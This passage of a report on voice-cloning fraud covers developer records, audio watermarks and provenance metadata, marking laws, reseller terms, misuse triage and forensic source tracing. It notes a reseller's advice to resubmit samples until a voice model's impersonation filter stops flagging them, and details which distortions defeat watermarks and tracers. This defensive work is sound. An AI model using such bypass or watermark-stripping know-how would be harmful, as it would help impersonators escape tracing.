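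Those retention periods offer little protection if the company closes. Gibbs (2026), in *Migrate from PlayHT to Inworld Realtime TTS After Shutdown*, writes that PlayHT deleted its users' voice data after it closed. Gibbs runs a rival service and was trying to win PlayHT's customers, and doesn't say what happened to billing or generation records. But somebody who learns today that a fraudster cloned their voice on PlayHT in 2025 may find that the sample is gone. A developer that is sold or shuts down should arrange for someone to hold its records until the normal period ends.

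### Marks that travel with the file

Records stay with the developer. A mark goes wherever the recording goes, and lets people outside the company discover whom to ask.

In 2023, Google DeepMind described how its watermarking system, SynthID, marks audio from its music tools. The software turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment, adds a pattern too slight for the ear to notice, and converts the chart back into sound. SynthID's detector can find the pattern without the original file.

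ElevenLabs began using SynthID in June 2026. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher reports the company's claims that the watermark adds no delay before speech begins, that each file gets its own pattern, and that nobody can copy the pattern onto audio ElevenLabs did not generate. If copying were possible, a forger could put the mark on a genuine recording to make it look fake. If ElevenLabs also stores each pattern with the account that requested the file, a detected mark could identify the customer. Fletcher does not say whether it does, only that the company's systems already trace content to users. The post includes no test figures and does not name phone calls among the conditions it says the mark survives.

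To address impersonation, ElevenLabs should have started by marking audio from its paid cloning plans. Fletcher writes that it began with ordinary text-to-speech recordings by free users, who can't clone voices. By the time of ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the mark also covered "select paid features", and the company planned to extend it to every plan and product during July. It has not confirmed there that it finished. Nothing made before June carries the mark, so its absence from an older clip doesn't show whether the clip was made with ElevenLabs.

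Provenance metadata is a statement of who made a file, with which tool and when. The software adds a hash of the content and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can confirm that the developer signed the statement and that nobody has altered the file since. ElevenLabs uses the main industry standard for this, C2PA, named after the coalition that maintains it. The signature is very hard to forge, but a screen recording or re-saved copy does not include it.

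The two methods can support each other. Fletcher hopes to have SynthID added to C2PA's list of "soft bindings", marks in the content that let software find a lost statement and reattach it. Software could then use the watermark to trace a clip that had lost its metadata back to the signed original.

### What marking laws require

Laws in several large markets now require developers to mark their tools' output. These laws differ most on whether the mark must identify the company whose tool made the recording, which matters a good deal to victims.

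| Law | Start | What the hidden mark must convey | Notice people can hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | The customer can choose to add one |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with extra time for older systems | That AI made or altered the content | Whoever uses a deepfake must disclose it |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | That AI made it, provider's name or code, content number | Required, with an exception on request |
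| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Unique identifier and the service that made it, where feasible | Required at the start of the audio |

An amending law, AB 853, moved the start date of California's Act from 1 January 2026 to August. The Act covers developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, so a small cloning site may not be covered. Covered developers must also offer a free detection tool, which may not disclose personal information about the customer. A victim can therefore learn that a particular company's system made the recording and take the identifier to that company, which alone can look up the account. This is a good arrangement as long as the company responds. From January 2027, AB 853 extends the Act to large platforms and to sites that host AI models.

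The European rule is weaker for this purpose because Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark showing that the content is artificial, and a developer could comply without naming itself. A bank in Milan could learn that the lawyer's voice was fake and still not know whom to contact. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with a watermark, and add fingerprints or logs where those fall short. The Commission proposed giving systems already on sale until February 2027 to comply with Article 50, but negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline up to 2 December 2026.

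China's measures let a service supply a file without the audible notice if the customer asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. This is sensible because the service is most likely to need the details of customers who want an unlabelled voice. India's rule for audio has no such exception and requires both a spoken disclosure at the beginning and a hidden identifier. The identifier is more useful because a fraudster can cut off the disclosure in seconds.

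None of the four laws requires a mark that tells the public which customer made a recording. They shouldn't, because such a mark would expose satirists and whistleblowers who use synthetic voices. The laws also do little about someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes the part that marks its output.

### Terms for resellers

A reseller can undo most of this work without meaning to. Sync sells software that matches a speaker's lips to new audio, and it uses ElevenLabs for the speech. Sync's *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service"* suggests that users whose voice ElevenLabs has flagged "try using a different audio sample until the error no longer appears", or make the audio with a different speech service and import it. This is reasonable advice for an honest user whose own voice the filter has misjudged, but it would help an impersonator just as much.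 The case also shows that a developer's block can reach a reseller's users, although the developer has no assurance about what the reseller does next.

The contract is the place to get it. A developer should require a reseller to:

- send a stable customer number with every request, while keeping the customer's name itself, so that the developer can spot repeated abuse without holding a second copy of everyone's identity;
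- apply customer and consent checks at least as strict as the developer's own, and keep the consent recordings;
- leave watermarks and metadata in place;
- keep its records for the same period as the developer, preserve them on request and answer an urgent tracing request within a day;
- suspend a customer when the developer gives good reason, and send flagged voices for review instead of suggesting another attempt;
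- impose the same terms on anyone it resells to in turn.

California already requires one of these terms. A developer covered by the state's Act must require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. Developers have to negotiate the other terms with resellers. A large reseller may refuse to share customer numbers with a developer that also competes with it, and a small one may not be able to find a customer's details outside working hours. The developer can respond by offering risky features, such as cloning from an upload, only to resellers that accept the full terms.

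Brookman also recommends a contract that settles who is liable if someone misuses the voice model. Making the reseller liable gives it a financial reason to check its customers, but only if it has the money to pay. A developer that relies on an indemnity from a three-person start-up still bears the risk, so it should run the consent check on its own servers.

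## Noticing misuse and deciding how urgent it is

Customer checks and reseller contracts keep out only some fraudsters. The developer has to find the others' recordings among millions of harmless ones, or wait for an outsider to complain. ElevenLabs seems to have waited in the case of the Biden call.

ElevenLabs says it now monitors for misuse in several ways. Its notice on the 2026 elections lists screening of the voice samples customers upload, automated checks that can block some content before the model produces it, and software that classifies finished audio to help staff review it. Its safety page adds internal investigations, information from outside organisations and a public reporting form. On that page, the company admits that its safeguards sometimes stop honest users and miss dishonest ones, but it gives no figures for either.

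Senator Hassan asked for such figures in her Joint Economic Committee letter, including how many unauthorised clones each company blocked before they were created and how many it caught only afterwards. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* includes a general statement from ElevenLabs about automated and human review. The other three companies did not immediately respond, and no detailed reply from any of the four appears to be public.

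### Screening the voice sample

A developer can first notice an impersonation when the customer uploads a voice sample, by comparing it with a blocked-voice list such as ElevenLabs' No Go Voices. ElevenLabs does not explain how it makes the comparison. The usual method is to convert each listed voice and the new sample to numbers, as a cloning model does, and refuse the sample if it is close enough to any listed voice. If the developer counts a rough match as close enough, the screen also blocks people who merely sound like a listed senator, but if it requires a near-exact match, a fraudster may get the senator's voice through by adding noise or shifting the pitch.

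ElevenLabs says the list covers public officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people, and that it updates the list in response to news, user reports, its own monitoring and new election cycles. The screen is well worth having for those people, because a match stops the fraud before any recording exists. ElevenLabs also seems to check voices later, when customers try to generate speech. Sync tells its customers that an error message at that stage may mean ElevenLabs has flagged the voice as a public figure's.

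A well-known person's cloned voice can still get past the screen. The actor David Bateson plays Agent 47 in the *Hitman* video games, and clones of his voice turned up in ElevenLabs' library. The voice had about 7,500 users, according to Piracy Monitor's *Illegally cloned voice of ‘Hitman’ game’s Agent 47 taken down*. The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for rights holders, reported the clones and got them removed, but it warned that people who had already used them would still have what they made.

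Private people have no such protection. The lawyer in the Fideuram fraud would probably not have been on a list of public figures, and neither would an ordinary person's grandson. Listing everyone wouldn't work, because each extra name adds another chance of a false match. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest sample has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching any given person on the list. The screen would block about one honest upload in 1,000 if the list had 1,000 names, and about 63% of them if it had a million. The developer would also have to hold voiceprints of a million people, many of whom had never heard of it. A short opt-in list for people such as finance directors, or anyone a fraudster has already cloned, is more practical.

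### Checking the script

The developer can also check the script before generating the speech. Synthesia, which makes videos of talking avatars for businesses, assesses every script before rendering the video, according to Voica (2026) in *Why we're partnering with Cinder*. Its competitor HeyGen scans material as customers upload or generate it, and moderators review what the software flags, according to HeyGen's *Built with security, ethics, and safety at its core*. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar combination of automated and human review and lists fraud and scams among its targets.

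The simplest check is to search for phrases that scammers often use. Hassan asks ElevenLabs whether it does this and how often it updates its list. A phrase list will catch a fraudster who reuses a known script. But "Grandma, I've had an accident, please don't tell Mum" could also come from a novel or a bank's fraud-awareness course, and "I can confirm the transaction, please go ahead today" could be an ordinary voicemail. A classifier, a model trained on past examples to sort content into types, can assess the whole passage. It still has little evidence to use when the passage is ordinary throughout, or when the fraudster splits the script into several requests.

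Software can assess the words better if it also considers the voice. Advice about when to vote is unremarkable in a campaign volunteer's voice but alarming in the president's. A request for money deserves more attention if the customer cloned the voice an hour ago from a conference video.

This check doesn't work on live voice conversion because the user types nothing. Transcribing the speech as it arrives would raise the same privacy problem as recording it, and the victim would hear the fraudulent request at about the same time as the software received it. Developers of live tools therefore rely more on checking the customer and the speaker's consent beforehand.

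Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from the companies. Voica reports that when the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tested AI video tools for a 2026 investigation of scams, Synthesia blocked crypto investment scams, political propaganda and deepfakes made without consent, while several other tools produced all three. The test is more persuasive because an independent broadcaster ran it, but Voica is Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and doesn't say how many attempts RTBF made. Synthesia has also said that a slightly altered test video of COVID-19 misinformation got through because a human moderator mistakenly approved it after the software had flagged it.

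### Watching what accounts do

Sometimes an account looks suspicious even though none of its clips do on their own. HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) reserves the right to remove users who operate as a network of accounts or give false personal information. A developer can look for both in its records. One card might have paid for six accounts, or a customer might have generated the same plea for bail money with 40 different first names.

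Failed attempts are useful evidence too. Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, trying to break the rules is a violation even if the attempt fails, so the company has grounds to investigate a customer who is blocked by the No Go screen five times and then uploads a slightly distorted sample.

Reviewing accounts takes time, and the customer usually has the file before the review is finished. Reviews also miss anyone who opens an account, makes one clip and never returns. When a reseller sells the audio, account review works only if the requests include customer numbers. HeyGen acknowledges that its checks vary by feature and do not establish that every voice or use has been authorised.

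### An illustrative day of alerts

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. A hypothetical service generates 2 million clips a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its filter flags 90% of the fraudulent clips and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so each day it flags 90 fraudulent clips and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 1,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 10,000
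- Review time at 60 clips an hour: 10,090 ÷ 60 ≈ 168 hours

Only about one alert in 112 is a fraud. If each reviewer checks clips for seven hours a day, the service needs 24 reviewers on duty every day. ElevenLabs had five moderators in January 2024, and they dealt with more than fraud. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that 99% of the use cases it saw were "in a positive realm". If the same share applied to the clips in this example, the other 1% would be 20,000 clips a day.

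Now suppose the service sends a flagged clip to a reviewer only if the account also shows two warning signs, such as being less than a week old and using a voice cloned that day. Assume that 80% of true alerts and 2% of false ones meet this condition.

| | Filter alone | Filter plus account signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent clips sent to reviewers | 90 | 72 |
| Honest clips sent to reviewers | About 10,000 | About 200 |
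| Fraudulent clips missed | 10 | 28 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 0.9% | 26% |
| Reviewer hours | 168 | 4.5 |

One person can now review the alerts in a day, but the service misses 18 more frauds. To cut false alerts this far without account signals, the developer would need a filter that wrongly flags one honest clip in 10,000 instead of one in 200. The developer may still catch some of the 18 later if it keeps the unreviewed alerts and returns to them when a complaint arrives. Fraudsters often make several clips, so a reviewer who confirms that one is fraudulent should check the account's whole history.

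The saving depends heavily on the assumed 2%. Many honest customers clone a voice on their first day because that is what they signed up to do. If 20% of the false alerts came from such accounts, the work would rise to about 35 hours.

A developer can measure how many of its alerts are false by reviewing a random sample of them. It can't measure missed frauds the same way, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged clips would almost certainly include none. It has to learn about those from outside reports or by having its own staff submit test scams.

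Synthesia publishes real figures, though they cover every kind of rule-breaking. In 2025, Voica writes, its software reviewed 11.58 million items and removed 841,957, or about 7%. He gives two different totals for human review, 382,792 and 441,086 items. Staff removed 70,272 of them, so 16% to 18% of what they reviewed broke the rules, far more than the 0.9% in the example. Users made 12,450 appeals and won about 31%. The 31% can't be applied to all removals, because users appealed only about 1.4% of them and are more likely to appeal when they are sure they are right.

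False alerts also delay customers. HeyGen tells users that it eventually approves many of the videos it holds as "pending" and that its support staff can't speed up the review. At Synthesia, a manual review can take more than 24 hours. A day's wait is usually manageable for a company making a training video, but not for a person using a synthetic voice in conversation.

### Reports from outside

Someone who gets a faked call from a grandson may know that the real grandson never called, which no filter could detect. But victims report only after the harm has begun, and many never contact the developer because they don't realise AI was involved or can't tell whose tool it was.

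Banks and payment companies can see where the money is going, which the developer can't. *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had blocked $4.7 million in attempted payments to a scam built on a deepfake of Musk. A tip from such a company could alert a developer to one customer who is deceiving many people. Researchers can often identify the likely tool, as Pindrop did. Police can connect victims in different towns, though they may be unwilling to discuss an open investigation.

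A useful report contains:

- the recording in its most original form or, failing that, the words as the victim remembers them;
- the date, time and time zone, with the phone number or web address;
- whose voice or face it imitates, and how the reporter knows that person;
- what the caller wanted, and whether a payment or a vote is close;
- any reference number from a bank or the police;
- a quick way to reach the reporter.

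Companies' own requirements for complaints vary widely. HeyGen asks for a link to the content or a copy of it, a reason and contact details, and Mistral AI, a French developer, has a similar form. Synthesia's *Content Integrity Policy* also requires a privacy complaint to include evidence that the content concerns the person complaining. Only individuals can use that procedure, so a bank could not use it to report an impersonation of its chairman.

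Google has a form for reporting that someone used its tools to generate your likeness. The person reporting must be an adult with a personal Google account, pass a selfie check and upload an image or video, because the form doesn't accept audio files. A grandmother deceived by a fake video of her grandson can't use it, since the face isn't hers. Google also blocks the submission if its software doesn't identify the file as made with Google AI. A similar rule at ElevenLabs would have stopped the New Hampshire attorney general from reporting the Biden call, because his copy scored 2% on the company's classifier. Developers should accept reports whatever the detector's result, and use that result to help assess them.

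According to ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, anyone can report illegal content to the company without logging in, and there is a separate form for people whose voice was used without their consent. Separating the two makes sense because they call for different checks. A warning about fraud should need no proof of identity, because checking it would waste time. Someone who wants a voice removed or permanently blocked should have to show that it is theirs. Fish Audio (2026), another voice-cloning company, verifies identity and ownership before it assesses a removal request.

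Some reports will be false. A campaign might try to silence a satirist, for example, and software can now write complaints in bulk. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors continued to abuse the copyright takedown system in late 2025, increasingly using AI. Some companies threaten to act against the complainant's account, which can work only if the form requires a login. The ticketing site Eventbrite may suspend users who repeatedly send unfounded complaints, according to its *EU DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026), and YouTube warns that it may close the accounts of people who give false information on its privacy form.

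A voice developer can test a report better because it can search its own records for the recording's words or sound. It has no reason to restrict anyone unless it finds a match, and even then it must establish whether the person whose voice was used agreed and what the recording was for. It should not penalise a frightened parent for reporting a human mimic as a machine. Nor should it tell the reporter who the customer is, since a stalker could file a false complaint to find out.

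The developer also has to decide when to tell the customer. For privacy complaints, Synthesia informs the customer and asks for a written response before making a final decision. That is fair when an employee objects to appearing in an old training video, but in a fraud it alerts the culprit, so the developer should first save the records and pause the voice.

### Deciding which case comes first

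Staff should rank these alerts and reports by asking whether harm is under way, how many people the recording can reach, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and how close a payment or vote is. The most serious answer should set the urgency level. If staff averaged the answers, a scam call to one grandmother could rank below a celebrity parody with a million views. The levels and times in this table are a proposal, not an industry standard.

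| Level | Typical case | Start within | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A victim is on the phone or paid within the past three days, or a fake of a candidate is spreading in the week before a vote | 15 minutes, at any hour | Tell the reporter to call the bank or election office, then save the records and pause the voice |
| High | Someone is using a clone on several targets, or a fake is spreading quickly, with no payment or vote close | 4 hours | Save the records, pause the voice and look for related accounts |
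| Moderate | Someone has cloned a voice without consent, but few people have heard the result | 1 working day | Save the records and ask the customer for proof of consent |
| Low | The recording is an obvious parody, or nothing in the records matches the complaint | 1 week | Have a reviewer consider the context before restricting anything |

The critical level includes recent payments because banks and courts can sometimes still recover or freeze the money, as they did with more than half of Fideuram's. Cash and cryptocurrency are much harder to recover, so a case is more urgent if the victim is about to pay that way. Once the money can't be recovered, a fast response can only help protect later victims.

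The person reporting the misuse should call the victim's bank, because the bank will act on the victim's word but may not know the developer. ElevenLabs' policy allows the company to give information to the police, regulators and other authorities if it believes this is necessary to prevent or respond to "a serious risk of offline harm". The policy doesn't mention banks.

Staff will often have to act before they know whether a report is true, so they should start with steps they can undo. Saving records does the customer little harm, and most customers can manage for an hour without one cloned voice. But someone who has lost their speech may be using the voice to talk, so staff should check for that before pausing it. They can decide whether to ban the customer once they know more.

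The first complaints about the Biden call came on a Sunday evening, when a small company may have nobody at work. Synthesia has human reviewers on duty around the clock. A developer that can't afford this could add a question to its reporting form asking whether money or a vote is at risk in the next few days. A "yes" would trigger a phone call to whoever is on call. Some people will answer untruthfully, which will lead to a few unnecessary calls at night.

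## Finding out which system and which account made a recording

Staff can save records and pause a voice on suspicion alone. Before doing more, they need to find out which system made the recording, and then which account. The evidence varies greatly in strength, and only some of it points to an account.

| Evidence | What it can identify | What defeats it in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| A match in the developer's own generation records | The request and the account | Deleted records, or a call nobody recorded |
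| A watermark | The system, and sometimes the request | Echo, noise and some kinds of compression |
| Provenance metadata | The system, and sometimes the request | Re-saving, screen recording, many uploads and every phone call |
| The developer's own classifier | The system, as a probability | Phone audio, short clips and new versions of the model |
| Source tracing by an outsider | A family of similar systems, as a probability | Phone audio, noise and systems missing from the training data |

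An intact signature in a file's metadata is at least as convincing as a watermark, but it ranks lower here because the complainant's copy of the file rarely still has one.

### Searching the developer's own records

The quickest search is for a distinctive phrase from the recording in the stored text of past requests. Staff can find one by transcribing the recording or writing down what the victim remembers. The search can also turn up accounts belonging to reporters and consumer groups, who sometimes re-create a notorious fake, as the Consumer Federation of America did with the Biden call. Staff therefore also need to check the times and rule out any request made after the victim heard the recording.

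If the wording is too common, or the developer did not store it, staff can compare acoustic fingerprints. These may distinguish recordings made by two customers who typed the same sentence, because many speech models vary timing and pitch slightly on every run.

Each comparison carries a small risk of a false match, and a large service has to make many comparisons. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) write in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a service holding millions of items needs a rate of one false match in 10 million comparisons, or lower. Even that rate is too high if the service compares a recording with every clip it has on file. The hypothetical service in the previous section, which generates 2 million clips a day, would have 730 million on file after a year, and a search of all of them would return about 73 false matches on average.

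- Searching the whole year: 730,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 73 false matches expected
- Searching one day: 2,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.2 false matches expected

Staff should therefore narrow the search by time, words and voice before relying on the fingerprint, and then play the best candidates beside the recording.

In the image tests that Kazempourradi and colleagues ran, most false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue. A voice service has near-copies too, since a customer may generate the same line 20 times until it sounds right. Confusing those attempts does little harm when they all belong to one account. The tests also found that adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched. A developer that uses both should compute the fingerprint from the finished, watermarked file. Fingerprints succeeded more often than watermarks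 on altered audio but less often on video, so a video developer has more reason to put effort into the watermark.

If a call wasn't recorded, staff have nothing to compare, and if the fraudster used live voice conversion, the developer may know only when an account was connected. Editing is a smaller obstacle. If a fraudster has joined pieces of several generated clips, staff can search for each piece separately, although a piece lasting only a second or two may match too many clips to be useful.

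### Reading a watermark

Detecting a watermark in a recording identifies the system that made it, and a number carried in the watermark could also identify the request that produced it.

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested two published watermarks, WavMark and Meta's AudioSeal, on 1,000 speech clips of up to 10 seconds. The table shows the share of marked clips in which the detector found the mark when it was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked clips.

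| What happened to the recording | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 or Opus compression at 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of all sound above 4 kHz | 100% | 100% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 100% |
| One pass through a neural codec, best and worst cases | 100% and 1% | 99% and 0% |

The first rows are encouraging because messaging and calling apps commonly use Opus, and a 4 kHz cut is roughly what an ordinary phone line does to a voice. Neural codecs are a newer kind of compression, in which one network reduces speech to a short code and another rebuilds the sound from it. They keep what a listener would notice, so they can discard watermarks, which are designed to go unnoticed. With several of these codecs, the detection rate was no better than the false-alarm rate. Juvela also built an experimental watermark to withstand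 neural codecs. Its detection rate was between 63% and 98% after a single codec, but only 25% with echo and 69% after the 4 kHz cut.

Recovering the number in a watermark is harder than detecting the watermark. In tests reported in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal was still detectable in 87% of clips after the volume was turned down to a tenth, but the full message was readable in only 35%. *CallShield* (2026) describes a watermark built for phone calls that keeps more than 90% of its individual bits under telephone distortion, but even on clean speech the whole message was recovered without errors only 67% of the time.

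Suppose a mark carries a 32-bit number and each bit is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. All 32 bits will then be right about 52% of the time (0.98³²). If each bit is right 90% of the time, that falls to about 3% (0.90³²).

A developer can avoid much of this problem by checking the recording against a suspected clip's number instead of trying to read an unknown number. Staff take a candidate clip from the records search and count how many bits in the recording match that clip's number. If they require at least 30 of the 32 bits to match, an unrelated clip has about a one in 8 million chance of passing. The right clip passes 97% of the time when each bit is 98% reliable, and 37% of the time when each is 90% reliable. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend this kind of test because the detectors for one family of image watermarks otherwise wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of unmarked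 images.

Recordings often go through harsher changes in real life than the filters used in laboratory tests. People often change a clip's speed before sharing it and pick up background noise when they re-record it (*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, 2025). In *FakeMark*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2025) used a retrained AudioSeal to label speech from different systems, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 85% after a speed change and to 72% with noise. The effect of noise depends on its type and loudness. With steady white noise, tests in *Latent Audio Watermarking* detected AudioSeal's watermark in only 52% of clips. The watermark in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) survives neural codecs and pitch changes but not trimming, which anyone might do before posting a clip.

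A determined person can often remove a watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a recording came from elsewhere. These results also don't show how well ElevenLabs's watermark, SynthID, would survive removal attempts, because its design is different.

### Checking provenance metadata

Signed metadata is quick to check but easily lost. Kazempourradi and colleagues list ordinary events that strip or invalidate it, including resizing and a platform's upload process. It is also lost in a phone call, which transmits sound without a file.

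Staff should ask for the original file, sent as an attachment, before accepting a screen recording. Sometimes an insider has it, as Carpenter did after the Biden call. The metadata could confirm within seconds which system made the file, and any identifier in it could lead straight to the request. More files should now carry some kind of mark from the start, because the EU's postponed marking deadline for older systems passed on 2 December 2026.

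### Running the developer's own classifier

A developer can train a classifier to recognise its own voices. The developer has an advantage over outsiders because it can generate as many examples as it likes from every version of its model. But a classifier gives only the probability that a recording came from the developer's system, and can't identify the account that made it. ElevenLabs's public classifier put that probability at 2% or 84% for the Biden call, depending on which copy reporters used. A developer should train and test its classifier on audio that has passed through phones and messaging apps, then publish the error rate for each condition. For a very short or badly degraded clip, "cannot tell" is a better result than a low percentage, which a reader may take as a denial.

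A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag a real recording as fake. Many speech generators now build sound with neural codecs, and an app can use the same kind of codec to compress a real voice. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector may learn to treat the codec's traces as a sign of fakery and so misclassify genuine compressed speech. A politician could then cite the developer's detector to disown a real voice message.

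Classifiers for faces have similar trouble with unfamiliar material. In *DeepfakeGenome*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 detectors trained on an older standard dataset against 59 other forgery methods. The best detector averaged 66% accuracy, even though the task was only to tell real from fake, not to name the method. Earlier benchmarks for naming the method typically covered fewer than 20 methods, which the researchers consider far from practical use, while *DeepfakeGenome* covers 100.

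### Tracing the source among known systems

Outsiders don't have the developer's records and often don't have its watermark detector. They can instead use source tracing, which tries to identify the system that made a recording from traces the system leaves in the audio by accident. In the simplest version, researchers train a tracer on clips from a fixed list of systems, then test whether it can tell which of those systems made each new clip.

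Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, report one of the best results. Their tracer works in three steps.

1. A general speech model, trained beforehand on 4.5 million hours of recordings, turns the clip into 1,024 numbers.
2. A further layer rearranges those numbers so that clips from one system lie close together, around a reference point for that system.
3. The tracer measures the angle between a new clip's numbers and each reference point, and picks the system with the smallest angle.

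The researchers used MLAAD v9, a public collection with 678 hours of synthetic speech from 140 systems in 51 languages. When a clip came from a system on the tracer's list, the tracer identified the right system 99.76% of the time, a measure called closed-set accuracy. A much simpler statistical method scored 99.59% using the same 1,024 numbers from the general speech model, so that model accounts for most of the accuracy.

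The 99.76% accuracy depends on what counts as one system. The researchers had merged versions of the same system, which left 110 classes. When they kept the versions separate, there were 120 classes and accuracy was 98.23%. The gap was wider in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026), which used the English part of an earlier release of MLAAD. Its tracer identified the right family of systems 99.65% of the time but the exact version only 88% of the time.

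Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, looked for the causes by training four speech systems on the same voice. Their F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a system's clips that the tracer finds with the share of its identifications that are right. The score was 0.98 for naming the type of system and about 0.5 for naming the exact saved version. It fell to between 0.34 and 0.66 when the researchers adapted the systems to a new voice and the tracer had examples only from before the change. When they swapped the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, the score was 0.55 to 0.63.

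Some cloning services adapt their model to a customer's voice in much the same way, so the drop matters for impersonation. However, the experiment tested only four systems and one new voice, and it did not cover "instant" cloning, which leaves the model unchanged.

*Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes* (2026) offers a possible explanation for these results. It treats a system's trace as a combination of its architecture, its training data and whatever those two don't account for, so systems with the same architecture or data share part of their trace. Two companies that build on the same open-weight model may therefore leave nearly identical traces. Pindrop allowed for this in its finding on the Biden call by including other systems with similar components.

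Unfamiliar speakers and languages also reduce accuracy. In *Perceptible or Not?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained three tracers on ten speech generators. On speech based on a different dataset, the best tracer's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 85.7%, and the weakest's from 73% to 52%. Barely audible changes to the sound cut accuracy by up to 48%. Negroni and colleagues' English-trained tracer averaged only 61% across 38 other languages, but 89% after they excluded four systems whose training clips all used a single speaker. Excluding those systems also removed four of the languages. Better training data could probably fix much of the problem.

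### Recognising an unknown system

In an actual case, the recording may come from a system that is not on the tracer's list. A tracer that can only choose from the list will then always attribute the recording to the wrong developer, so it needs to be able to return "unknown".

Neamtu and colleagues' tracer measures how far a clip lies from the nearest reference point and labels the clip unknown if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to catch 95% of clips from a group of unknown systems. The tracer then wrongly labelled 2.04% of clips from known systems as unknown, which the paper calls the "false positive rate". Without merged versions, the rate was 9.59%.

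The 2.04% figure measures how often the method fails to identify a system on its list, not how often it blames the wrong developer. A developer is blamed for someone else's clip when a clip from an unknown system gets past the threshold, which is set to let about 5% of such clips through. That 5% assumes that future systems will resemble the ten the researchers used to set the threshold.

That assumption can fail badly. Negroni and colleagues tested their tracer on 11 newer families of systems, and it rejected an average of 69% of their clips, ranging from 94% for one system to 2% for another called Veena. For 99.7% of Veena's clips, the nearest match was a known system called Orpheus. Veena and Orpheus use the same underlying language model, so the match reflected a real relationship but identified the wrong system. For Qwen2.5-Omni, another new system, the nearest match in 27% of clips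 was the commercial company Resemble AI. The rejection step caught 86% of Qwen2.5-Omni's clips, but an investigator who skipped it would have repeatedly accused Resemble AI.

### Phone lines and compression

For 38 of the 44 families in that study, the most distinctive trace was above 3 kHz. An ordinary phone line carries little sound above about 3.4 kHz, so a call would probably remove much of the evidence.

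Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, tested several kinds of distortion one at a time. Cutting everything above 4 kHz lowered the scores of tracers built on two general speech models by 2 to 19 percentage points, and those of a third tracer by 62 to 77. Some tracers evidently get enough information from the lower frequencies, but a user can't assume that a particular one does.

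Shi also tested a scaled-down version of the method behind the 99.76% result. Its score barely fell after Opus compression at 32 kbit/s, and fell by between about 1 and 7 points after the coding used on traditional phone networks. It fell by 9 to 12 points after the 4 kHz cut, 41 to 71 with loud noise, and 48 to 54 after MP3 compression at a very low 8 kbit/s. A real call can combine several of these conditions, and Shi did not test combinations. The tests also had only three to five sources to choose from, and in one of the two collections the sources were codecs instead of complete speech systems.

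Watermarks and tracers tend to fail under different conditions. In tests by Ge and colleagues, the retrained AudioSeal watermark was right for 9% to 17% of clips after three neural codecs, while a tracer that worked from spectrograms was right for 71% to 88%. With background noise, the watermark was right for 72% of clips and the tracer for 50%. Running both is therefore worthwhile, particularly when nobody knows how many apps a clip has passed through.

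### Comparing two recordings

Investigators sometimes have several recordings and want to know whether the same system made them all. They can compare the recordings directly, even if the system isn't on a list of known systems.

Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, use one network to reduce each clip to a set of numbers and a second network to turn the two sets into a similarity score. A score above a threshold counts as a match. The researchers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. It was 10.5% for 41 generators absent from the training data, but 31.1% and 25.6% on two other collections. In a separate test, shortening the clips from four seconds to half a second raised the error rate from 14.5% to 24.9%.

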